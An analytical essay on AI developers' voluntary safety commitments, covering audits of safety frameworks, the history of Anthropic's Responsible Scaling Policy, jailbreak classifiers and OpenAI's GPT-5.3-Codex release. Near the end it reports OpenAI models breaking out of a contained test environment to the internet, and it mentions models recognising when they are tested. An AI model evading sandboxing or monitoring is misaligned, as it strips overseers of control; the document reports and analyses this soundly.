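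Researchers could test whether the promises changed companies' conduct by scoring the same companies on the same indicators as of June 2023, along with developers that signed nothing. If the signatories improved more than the others, that would suggest the promises helped. The scoring would be laborious because companies often remove old documents from their websites, but much of the evidence should survive in web archives.

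### Promises too vague to check

At Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which is much easier to verify. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, identified twelve companies that had done so and six that had not, including Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu. They examined what the twelve frameworks committed the companies to do.

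The assessment scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the people who make the decisions. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0%, if the framework did not mention the matter, to 100%, if it met the highest standard. Firm commitments scored higher than statements that a company "may" do something.

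Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, while the median was 18% and Cohere came last with 8%. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, not the version it adopted in February 2026. The scores are low, but the researchers deliberately chose an aspirational standard, and AI risk management is much younger than aviation safety. Comparing the companies with each other is more useful. A framework that combined the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

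The gap was widest in governance, where such a combined framework would score 75% and the median score was 20%. Risk committees, internal auditors and senior risk officers are already used in banking and nuclear power, so companies can appoint them without new research. Only Anthropic's framework clearly provided for a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Weaknesses in risk analysis may be harder to fix, because the methods might not exist yet.

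Stelling and colleagues found that vague wording often makes it impossible to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise without pausing. Every framework also scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, because the frameworks used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without conditions that an outsider could measure.

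Some frameworks also depend on what rivals do. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so Meta's restriction could lapse if a rival released an equally dangerous model. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, on the ground that it would then add little to the danger. Each clause is defensible alone, but if every developer has one, a single careless company can give all the others grounds to loosen their rules.

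California's SB 53 may now encourage developers to make vague commitments. It requires large developers to publish frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. A company therefore takes on more legal risk by writing that it "will" do something than by writing that it "may." Lawmakers could avoid this by prescribing some minimum content, as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does for its signatories.

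None of the twelve frameworks promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Under the terms METR obtained from Anthropic in October 2026, the company cannot veto findings on risks and incidents. This goes further than any of the frameworks did, and shows that a company can do more, as well as less, than its written policy promises.

### Promises that became weaker

An audit can show more when it compares the same company's promises at two dates. Stelling and colleagues did this for xAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which both revised their frameworks during the study:

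| Subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| xAI: outside testing of safeguards | Committed to it | Only says that it may give outside testers unredacted publications |
| xAI: contacting law enforcement | Would notify them immediately | May notify them |
| Google DeepMind: AI that speeds up AI research | Gave the example of twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress | "Substantially" faster than historical rates |
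| Google DeepMind: who reviews decisions | Named three internal councils | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |

Neither company clearly justified the changes. The new wording makes carelessness harder for outsiders to detect, but it does not prove that either company became less careful. The researchers point out that a company can simplify its public document while strengthening its internal practice.

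The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes a broader retreat. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published this fourth edition in July. Up to 3 June, its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators from company documents, news reports, other organisations' assessments and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in up to six areas, including risk assessment, governance and preparation for existential risks. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged those results across areas.

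Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI had received a C+ in the previous edition. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a dangerous limit. Some now made a pause depend on their competitors. The institute's reviewers were especially critical of Anthropic, which had replaced its commitment to pause with a commitment to consider pausing under certain conditions. One reviewer wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

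Stelling and colleagues judge the same decision more favorably because Anthropic published extensive reasons for it. They cite it as evidence that companies can revise their frameworks openly. Both judgments can be right, since a company can explain a change thoroughly and still leave the public with less protection.

By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. But all three made their support conditional on several leading companies, including some in the United States and China, stopping together under terms that others could verify. None of the companies offered to stop first. The Future of Life Institute adds that the proposals did not define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

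Between 2024 and 2026, the same four developers also gradually reversed earlier bans on military use of their models and joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence partnerships. Anthropic kept some restrictions and lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Amodei was later asked about his company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. If so, Anthropic kept its remaining promise, which was much narrower than its original ban.

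These reversals count against the strongest form of entrenchment, since all four companies gave up rules they had publicly adopted, much as hundreds of firms let their 2020 climate targets disappear. The reversals also fit the prediction that developers drop commitments when these become expensive, but the index does not examine the circumstances in which each company changed its rules, so it cannot show whether the companies were responding to commercial pressure or had sincerely changed their minds.

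Some revisions expanded the frameworks instead of weakening promises. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and use of models inside the company. Meta added detail on how it identifies threats. A framework can therefore cover more dangers while committing the developer to less about each one.

### How much depends on the scorers

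The three audits give very different impressions of the same companies:

| Company | White House commitments (end of 2024) | Safety framework (2025) | Safety index (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | – |
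| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – |
| G42 | – | 24% | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | F |
| Magic | – | 11% | – |
| Naver | – | 10% | – |

OpenAI's score in the second column is less than half its score in the first because the two audits measured different things. Wang and colleagues mostly checked whether a company could show that it had done something, while Stelling and colleagues assessed how closely its written rules matched those of mature dangerous industries. The percentages therefore mean little outside their own audit. The order of the companies is more informative, and all three audits put Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two places.

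The audits share some of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence when it assessed safety frameworks, although its own reviewers assigned the grades. It also drew on AI Lab Watch's tracking of safety research. All the audits use the companies' own documents, which gives an advantage to developers that publish a lot.

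The scores also depend on how the commitments are weighted. Wang and colleagues gave each indicator one point, so public reporting, with seven indicators, counted more than twice as much as protecting model weights, with three. Giving all eight commitments equal weight lowers the average score in their detailed results from 53% to 49% and puts Microsoft ahead of Google. This is a small change, but neither calculation reflects how much harm a broken promise could do. A reader who cares mainly about catastrophic risks would probably give much more weight to preventing the theft of a powerful model than to offering computer courses for students.

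SaferAI assessed the frameworks against its own criteria, which came from a risk-management proposal that three of the assessors had helped write. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also contributed to G42's framework, which ranked third. They published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can at least check whether they scored G42 too generously.

The Future of Life Institute let each reviewer decide how much each indicator mattered, and it keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C reflects broad agreement or a B and a D. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are also questionable measures of safety, because a careful company could reasonably decline to do what they measure. One is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. The other is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence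 (AI far more capable than people) until scientists agree that it is safe.

### Disclosure and conduct

Missing information affects companies in the index very differently. Mistral, which came last, did not answer the survey and had not published a framework, so reviewers had little to assess. If Mistral has good internal safeguards, its grade understates them. But the low grade is partly deserved, because customers and regulators cannot rely on safeguards they know nothing about, and Mistral had promised at Seoul to publish a framework.

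A company can also lose marks for being open. OpenAI was the only company to disclose when outside safety tests took place relative to its own staff's use of its models. It said outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad internal use, and the index recommends that it assess the risks of internal use earlier. Other developers may also use their models widely in-house before outside testing is finished, without disclosing it.

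Audits get closer to measuring conduct when they use evidence the company did not choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute's review of whistleblowing considered news reports and complaints alongside written policies. Reviewers concluded that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. Meta, for example, had a reasonable policy but was enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising the company. This is the clearest sign in the three audits of a gap between policy and practice, though it rests partly on disputed allegations.

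Companies also judge themselves generously. Meta claimed to have kept its promise to share information with other companies and governments by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues did not accept this because the promise went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems. Anthropic did better by publishing a page that matches each of its commitments with what it has done, which helps outsiders find the evidence even if they consider it insufficient.

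Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on every commitment six months after signing and explain what they changed because of it. These explanations would help, but a company would be tempted to credit the commitment for work it had already planned. A list of the company's existing practices, written before it signed and checked by an outsider, would be much harder to embellish.

Without such a baseline, none of the audits can show whether a developer behaved differently than it would have if it had promised nothing. Even the abandoned pause pledges don't show that promises have no effect, because a pledge dropped after two years may have made the company more careful until then.

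## Anthropic's scaling policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented safety framework because Holden Karnofsky, an insider, has publicly described both the good and the harm it did inside the company. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, began advising Anthropic on its own policy about a year later, and joined the company full-time in January 2025. He then led the rewrite that removed the commitment to pause. His account adds to audits of what developers publish by describing what staff did because of a promise and the pressure they felt while trying to keep it.

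### From version 1.0 to version 2.2

Anthropic published the first version of its scaling policy on 19 September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each stricter than the one below. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic was to have stronger protection against misuse and theft in place. Anthropic (2026) explains in its announcement of version 3.0 that it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left the higher levels largely undefined, because it did not yet know what safeguards more capable models would need.

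The policy committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) reproduces an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, quoted this commitment to a critic. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

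The early versions of the policy also made an exception for what rivals might do, which Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception, which sat in a footnote, allowing itself to lower its safeguards if any other developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the danger, including from its own models, and press the American government to regulate.

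| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Introduces the safety levels and the commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Tests less often; replaces fixed tests with a general case that a model is safely below the threshold; adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a weapons threshold; drops the promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
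| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the commitment to pause; adds roadmaps and risk reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold; states that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review and approve the reviewers |
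| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold again; narrows staff access to unredacted reports |

Anthropic sometimes loosened a rule after failing to meet it. In its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls from the policy's first year. It finished one round of tests three days late and changed a test of autonomy without updating the policy. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and those in one area weren't designed to show the safety margin that the policy required. Version 2.0 of the policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic had respectable reasons for these changes, since rushing made the tests worse and nobody could yet measure the margin reliably. Its disclosure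 of even a three-day delay also suggests that it wasn't intent on defending its record.

The change in May 2025 deserves more suspicion because it came in the same month that Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. Until then, the security standard had excluded only insiders working for highly sophisticated states. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, so a few employees capable of stealing a model made little difference. That may be right, but Karnofsky says some people at the company had understood ASL-3 to include protection against skilled employees with authorised access, which would have been unrealistic to achieve in the time available. Anthropic seems to have changed the rule at least partly to match what it had managed to build.

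### How the policy produced jailbreak defences

Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk from its models was low, although it had not shown that the risk was high. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, and a large laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. Anthropic therefore applied the stricter safeguards in an uncertain case, rather than bending its assessment to avoid them.

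The main new defence was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that screen what users type and what the model writes, and block dangerous material. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, the tricks users try to get a model past its safeguards. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have reached its present resistance to jailbreaks, for the uses it worries about most, without something very much like the policy. Researchers prioritised the classifiers largely because the policy required results.

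Inventing the classifiers was easier to organise than deploying them. Engineers had to build them into the systems that serve customers, keep them fast and cheap to run, and update them as those systems changed. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure partners selling the models on other platforms ran the same defences. These people had different managers, priorities and opinions about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without a shared target, only some teams would have made the effort, leaving the defences weak.

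The published target created what Karnofsky calls common knowledge. Every team knew that the company's leaders had endorsed the goal, and knew that the other teams knew it too. An engineer asking a busy product team for help didn't have to start by proving that jailbreaks mattered. If the team refused, the engineer could escalate it to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, who followed decisions across many departments. Leaders had a reason to back the engineer, because missing a standard the company had publicly associated with safety would have been embarrassing. Karnofsky thinks the policy had most of its effect through this sort of pressure. He doubts that anyone ever sacrificed every other objective to meet a safety goal.

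Anthropic also wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky, who worked on it, found that collecting the evidence in one place exposed the weakest parts of the argument. When staff later proposed to loosen a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This is close to what the laboratory experiments on accountability predict when people know before making a decision that they will have to justify it.

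In October 2024, seven months before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic published a plan for the standard with four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring of past conversations, and rapid response to new jailbreaks. So the company did not invent the link between policy and safeguards afterwards. It might have built the safeguards without the policy, though, since no business wants to be known for helping a terrorist. Other developers have introduced similar classifiers. Anthropic counts this as a success for its example, but it could also mean that any leading developer would have had them by then.

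It would be more informative to compare Anthropic's defences against different dangerous uses. The ASL-3 deployment standard concentrated on chemical and biological weapons. If the policy caused the improvement, defences against those weapons should have improved more than defences against dangerous uses the standard did not cover. Karnofsky wonders whether moderate protection across many topics would have been better than strong protection on a few, which suggests that the effort did follow the policy. However, Anthropic might have put biology first even without the policy, because the potential harm is so large. Karnofsky is also unsure whether the results justified the work.

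### Mixed effects on security

The policy had a more doubtful effect on information security. It prompted a company-wide effort, and Anthropic built up its security teams faster than it otherwise would have. Much of the work went into protecting model weights, particularly by limiting how quickly data can leave the company's systems. Weights are very large files, so a thief who can only copy them slowly is easier to catch.

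Karnofsky considers those limits a reasonable bet but is less sure that protecting model weights deserved so much attention. He worries that the company neglected duller improvements that would have protected it against many kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Anthropic could not have met the stricter interpretation, and it could probably have met the looser one without the new data limits. If Karnofsky is right, this was a mild case of means-ends decoupling, in which the company kept its security promise but spent some of its effort on the wrong measures.

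### Pressure on the risk assessments

The incentives became much worse at the next level, ASL-4. Anthropic had never fully defined it, but staff generally understood that it would require protecting the weights against state-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be much the same. Anthropic cites a RAND report on model security that describes protection against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

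According to Karnofsky, the urgency that had driven ASL-3 then disappeared. Staff could try projects that would probably fail and waste resources, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement would not take effect soon. He thought that declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have badly damaged the company, with little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on schedule, but he does not think anyone made an unreasonable call.

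Karnofsky's admission is evidence of the distortion that the reputation model predicts when a company grades its own models and an honest verdict would be very expensive. The admission is more credible because it embarrasses Anthropic, but Karnofsky was arguing for a new policy at the time and had reason to stress the faults of the old one.

The closest public example of the pressure Karnofsky describes is Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. Anthropic determined that the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, which was the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one. However, if the model had crossed the old threshold, Anthropic would have had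 to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. The pressure would have been far greater at the thresholds that implied a pause, and Anthropic never declared that a model had reached one of those under the old policy.

Karnofsky concludes that a public target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. He compares it to running five kilometres: he would run faster trying to beat his own record than trying to beat the world's. The reputation model gives the same result. Suppose that missing a target would lose a company 10 in trust, and that a serious effort would raise its chance of success from 20% to 70%. The effort is then worth 5. If the effort would raise the chance only from zero to 1%, it is worth 0.1, and the company has almost no reason to try. But finding that the model has not reached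 the threshold would still save the full 10. Increasing the penalty to 100 makes the effort worth 1 and the convenient finding worth 100, so stricter enforcement of an impossible target mainly rewards distortion. (The numbers are illustrative.)

One objection is that the ASL-4 target was impossible only for a company determined to keep pace with its rivals, since Anthropic could have kept its promise by pausing. People valued the commitment to pause because it would apply when safeguards were not ready. Karnofsky answers that pausing alone would not have made the world safer. He argues that Anthropic would face a long "grey zone" in which it could no longer show that its models were safe but could not persuade anyone else that they were dangerous. A company that paused then would look alarmist, and its competitors would find it easier to recruit staff and raise money. This is a serious argument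 against pausing, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic promised to pause.

### Version 3.0 and its revisions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company kept its ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain them. The demanding measures, including security against state-backed theft of model weights, became recommendations for the industry.

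The changed treatment of rivals is easiest to see by taking a model that has reached a dangerous threshold before Anthropic has adequate safeguards for it:

| Anthropic's position | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival is close behind | Pause | Pause | Delay until the risk is contained or the lead is no longer significant |
| A close rival lacks strong safeguards | Pause, except in an "extreme emergency" | May lower its safeguards, while acknowledging the danger and lobbying for regulation | No promise to delay |
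| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Pause | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |

(The last column applies only to models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.)

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could lower if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards that it will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Usually, several companies are close to the frontier and it is hard to prove that all of them are careful, so this case matters most in practice. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

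The company promised two kinds of document in place of the pause. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". The company grades its own progress and says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it failed to reach it. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, must assess the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why the benefits justify that danger. If Anthropic relies on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body set up to hold the company to its public mission) must approve the report. Outside review is required only when a report covers a model above the AI research threshold and has significant redactions, and Anthropic itself judges whether both conditions are met.

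The reports are more substantial than a typical announcement. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight linked claims about misalignment, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising more often than expected that they are being tested. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), METR questioned the methodology of one of these reports but agreed that the risk was low. This is modest evidence that a detailed report gives outsiders something to criticise.

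Anthropic has also met some of its roadmap goals. By early April 2026 it had launched its unconventional security research projects and finished an internal report on data retention. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a harder goal, which was to find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in the company's reward programme. The company had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 2027, but it built an automated system and declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026. This fits Karnofsky's theory of achievable targets, although the company also chose the goals and judged for itself whether it had met them.

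The later revisions of the policy strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April, Anthropic gave the Trust more power over outside review. In July, it stopped sharing fully unredacted reports with all staff who have regular clearance and guaranteed them only to at least 200 employees, citing the sensitivity of the material and the company's growth. It also changed the AI research threshold for the second time in just over three months. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, leaving overall progress steady. The company argues that it wants to detect runaway acceleration and that this has proved hard to define. This reason is coherent, but repeatedly adjusting a threshold as models approach it is also one of the signs of entrenchment. The threshold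 may soon have mattered in practice, since Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), summarising the Financial Times, says that Anthropic activated part of the policy in November.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic's best-known critics on this point fault it for letting people believe it was bound by the old policy, benefiting from that belief, and then saying it had never been bound. They do not think it should have kept the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, calls the policy unworkable and says abandoning it was right. Mowshowitz thinks announcing the change early was better than silently breaking the commitment when a model was ready.

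Habryka says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance, and that Anthropic would pause if it could not protect itself from state-backed hackers. In the clearest written example, a critic complained that the policy did not say when Anthropic would pause, and Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and called such complaints "exceedingly lazy takes". He seems to have been sincere, since he predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause.

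The critics say that some people took jobs at Anthropic because of these assurances, and others stopped objecting to those who did. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, adds that staff used the commitments to dismiss critics and to argue for voluntary promises when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. If that is true, the promise did some harm even before Anthropic dropped it. Mowshowitz also sees a pattern, in which Anthropic had earlier let people believe that it would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, later did so, and then pointed out that it had never strictly promised not to.

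More generally, critics argue that a promise the company can revise at will is not a commitment. If Anthropic's leaders would rewrite the policy whenever they thought a pause unwise, then a pause always depended on their opinion at the time, regardless of the policy's thresholds. Mowshowitz points out that public anger was the only penalty for breaking the promise, so Karnofsky's complaint that people react badly to revisions is a complaint about enforcement. He now wants Anthropic to say that it is "intending" to do things, and to keep the word "committed" for promises it cannot take back.

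Karnofsky replies that he wanted targets that would drive safety work and provide a model for regulation, and that the aim was never for one company to pause voluntarily. He notes that the policy always allowed for revision and for reckless rivals. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving a stronger impression, but he wants people to judge each revision on its merits, because rigid promises about a fast-changing technology can lock a company into measures that do not help. Hubinger says he described where the lines were but did not claim they would never move. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the change was a U-turn and said that stopping model training while competitors were "blazing ahead" would not have helped anyone.

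Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, concedes in reply to critics that much of the original text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were. He says this showed poor judgement, including his own. He denies that there was ever a stricter secret understanding, and says the early versions contained huge ambiguities. His concession goes against his own interest, so it is good evidence that the commitments gave the impression critics describe. It is less certain how many people relied on that impression. Karnofsky says he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom.

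The exception for rivals is a weak defence of the change. It was in the policy from the start, but in 2023 it applied to almost nothing less than an impending global catastrophe. Anyone who joined the company that year could reasonably have expected a pause in most of the situations where version 3.0 does not commit the company to one. Still, a revisable promise has some force, and the critics go too far if they mean otherwise. Karnofsky began pushing for the new policy in February 2025 and needed a year of hard work to get it. A promise that takes a year to undo will constrain many of a company's ordinary decisions, but not one its leaders can foresee a year ahead.

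Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's rewrite of its scaling policy but later accepted it. They think the alternatives were to pause and fall behind, or to keep the promise to pause and invoke the exception, which would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much danger it was adding. They would rather Anthropic admitted its limits. They still expect that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because admitting such risks in a report will attract less scrutiny than openly breaking a promise. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

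### A separate framework for California's law

While Anthropic was rewriting its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, it also had to publish a framework to comply with California's SB 53. It could have used the Responsible Scaling Policy, but just before the law took effect it published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, objects to this arrangement. Writing for the group in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher says that the new framework is much less detailed than the policy and defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The law therefore enforces Anthropic's vague framework but not its detailed policy. An auditor who checked compliance with the framework would probably find that the company had complied, because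 the requirements are so easy to meet. Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI regulation, made a similar criticism in October 2026. He said that the framework has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally, and that no other company had previously produced a weaker alternative to its own policy.

Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on its most important measures instead of expanding it to meet every legal duty, and that SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by specific thresholds, while Anthropic uses the term more broadly. Those are ordinary reasons for a separate document, but they do not explain why it had to be weaker. SB 53 fines companies that break their own frameworks, which would explain the weaker commitments.

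The arrangement also made the February rewrite easier, because Anthropic could drop the commitment to pause without changing the document it had written for the regulator. This case is discouraging for anyone who hopes voluntary promises will become law. The law came to require a published framework, which Anthropic counts as a success for its policy, but it did not include the strictest promises, which Anthropic later dropped.

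### What an insider's account can establish

Most of the detailed evidence comes from people with a stake in Anthropic. Karnofsky is a senior employee married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, and was defending a policy he had designed. Kaplan is a founder, and Hubinger and Thomas work there. The company filed for a stock-market listing in the autumn of 2026, so its reputation for safety directly affects the value of their shares. The critics are not neutral either. Habryka had argued since 2023 that people worried about AI should press governments to slow it down instead of relying on company policies, and the policy's failure supports his argument.

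As an insider, Karnofsky can report who attended the meetings, what argument persuaded a reluctant team and what he felt when a threshold approached, which nobody outside could. He can't know how Anthropic would have behaved without a policy, and because he shared the pressure he describes, it could have biased his view that no assessment was unreasonable. The METR employees now working at Anthropic might be able to check that view against drafts of the assessments and comments from anyone who disagreed.

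The caution hypothesis explains the ASL-3 period best. Anthropic had a clear target, could reach it at what it calls reasonable expense, and did new work before and after the deadline. The hypothesis explains the later period poorly, because Anthropic removed the most burdensome clause from its policy before any model had clearly triggered it. The removal fits better with the prediction that promises have no effect once they become burdensome.

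Some evidence also supports entrenchment. Assessors were under pressure, and for a year Karnofsky thought the policy was distorting work every day but could not yet replace it. Yet the company did replace it and took a good deal of abuse for doing so, whereas a thoroughly entrenched company would have kept the policy to avoid that abuse. The abuse may have a lasting effect, because a rival's executives who saw it could reasonably decide that it is safest to promise less.

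## What developers did when a promise became costly

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment before any model had clearly triggered it, so its history does not show what a developer does once a promise seems to apply. Several developers faced that situation in 2025 and 2026. Some released the model anyway and argued that the promise did not cover it. Others gave up a contract, shelved a model or delayed a training run, usually in public.

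### Releases that seemed to break a promise

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, meaning that it might remove bottlenecks that limit how many cyberattacks people can carry out. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires protection against theft for a High model, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use.

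OpenAI put months of work into preventing misuse of GPT-5.3-Codex, but for its own staff's use of the model it had only a monitoring system that reviewed activity after the fact. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI concedes that such monitoring would not be adequate for a formal case that internal use was safe. A note in the report gives OpenAI's explanation that its framework was ambiguously worded and that it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

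The framework gives this reading some support. Its entry for High cyber ability uses the phrase "in conjunction with" in the column that describes the risk, but the column that lists the required safeguards contains no such condition. The framework also links long-range autonomy in High models to a report on misalignment safeguards, so the drafters may well have had the combination in mind. But an ordinary reader in 2025 would have concluded that every High model needed the safeguards, and OpenAI announced the narrower reading on the same day it needed to rely on it.

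The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules and argued that it should have clarified any unclear rule before the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, the advocate who criticised Anthropic's compliance framework, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law, and that both its tests and its internal experts had found no long-range autonomy.

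The evidence on autonomy was mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". American government testers found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of work. But it solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in one test by the security company Irregular. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute measures.

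OpenAI could not prove that the model had High cyber ability, so it cautiously assumed that it did. But when it could not measure long-range autonomy well, it treated the lack of evidence as a reason to do without the safeguards. The cautious assumption about cyber ability also limited the model's release. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not immediately give customers the full access that would have let them run the model automatically at scale, and that it created a programme for vetted security professionals.

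In the reputation model, a company avoids a promise by declaring that its AI system has not reached a threshold. OpenAI instead admitted that its system might have crossed the threshold, then narrowed what crossing it required. Inspectors who looked only for distorted test results would miss this change.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a contained test environment and reached the internet. The misalignment safeguards addressed a similar danger, which the framework describes as models getting around the company's own sandboxing and monitoring. Nobody has shown that the missing safeguards would have prevented the break-out, but the incident makes OpenAI's decision in February to do without them look worse.

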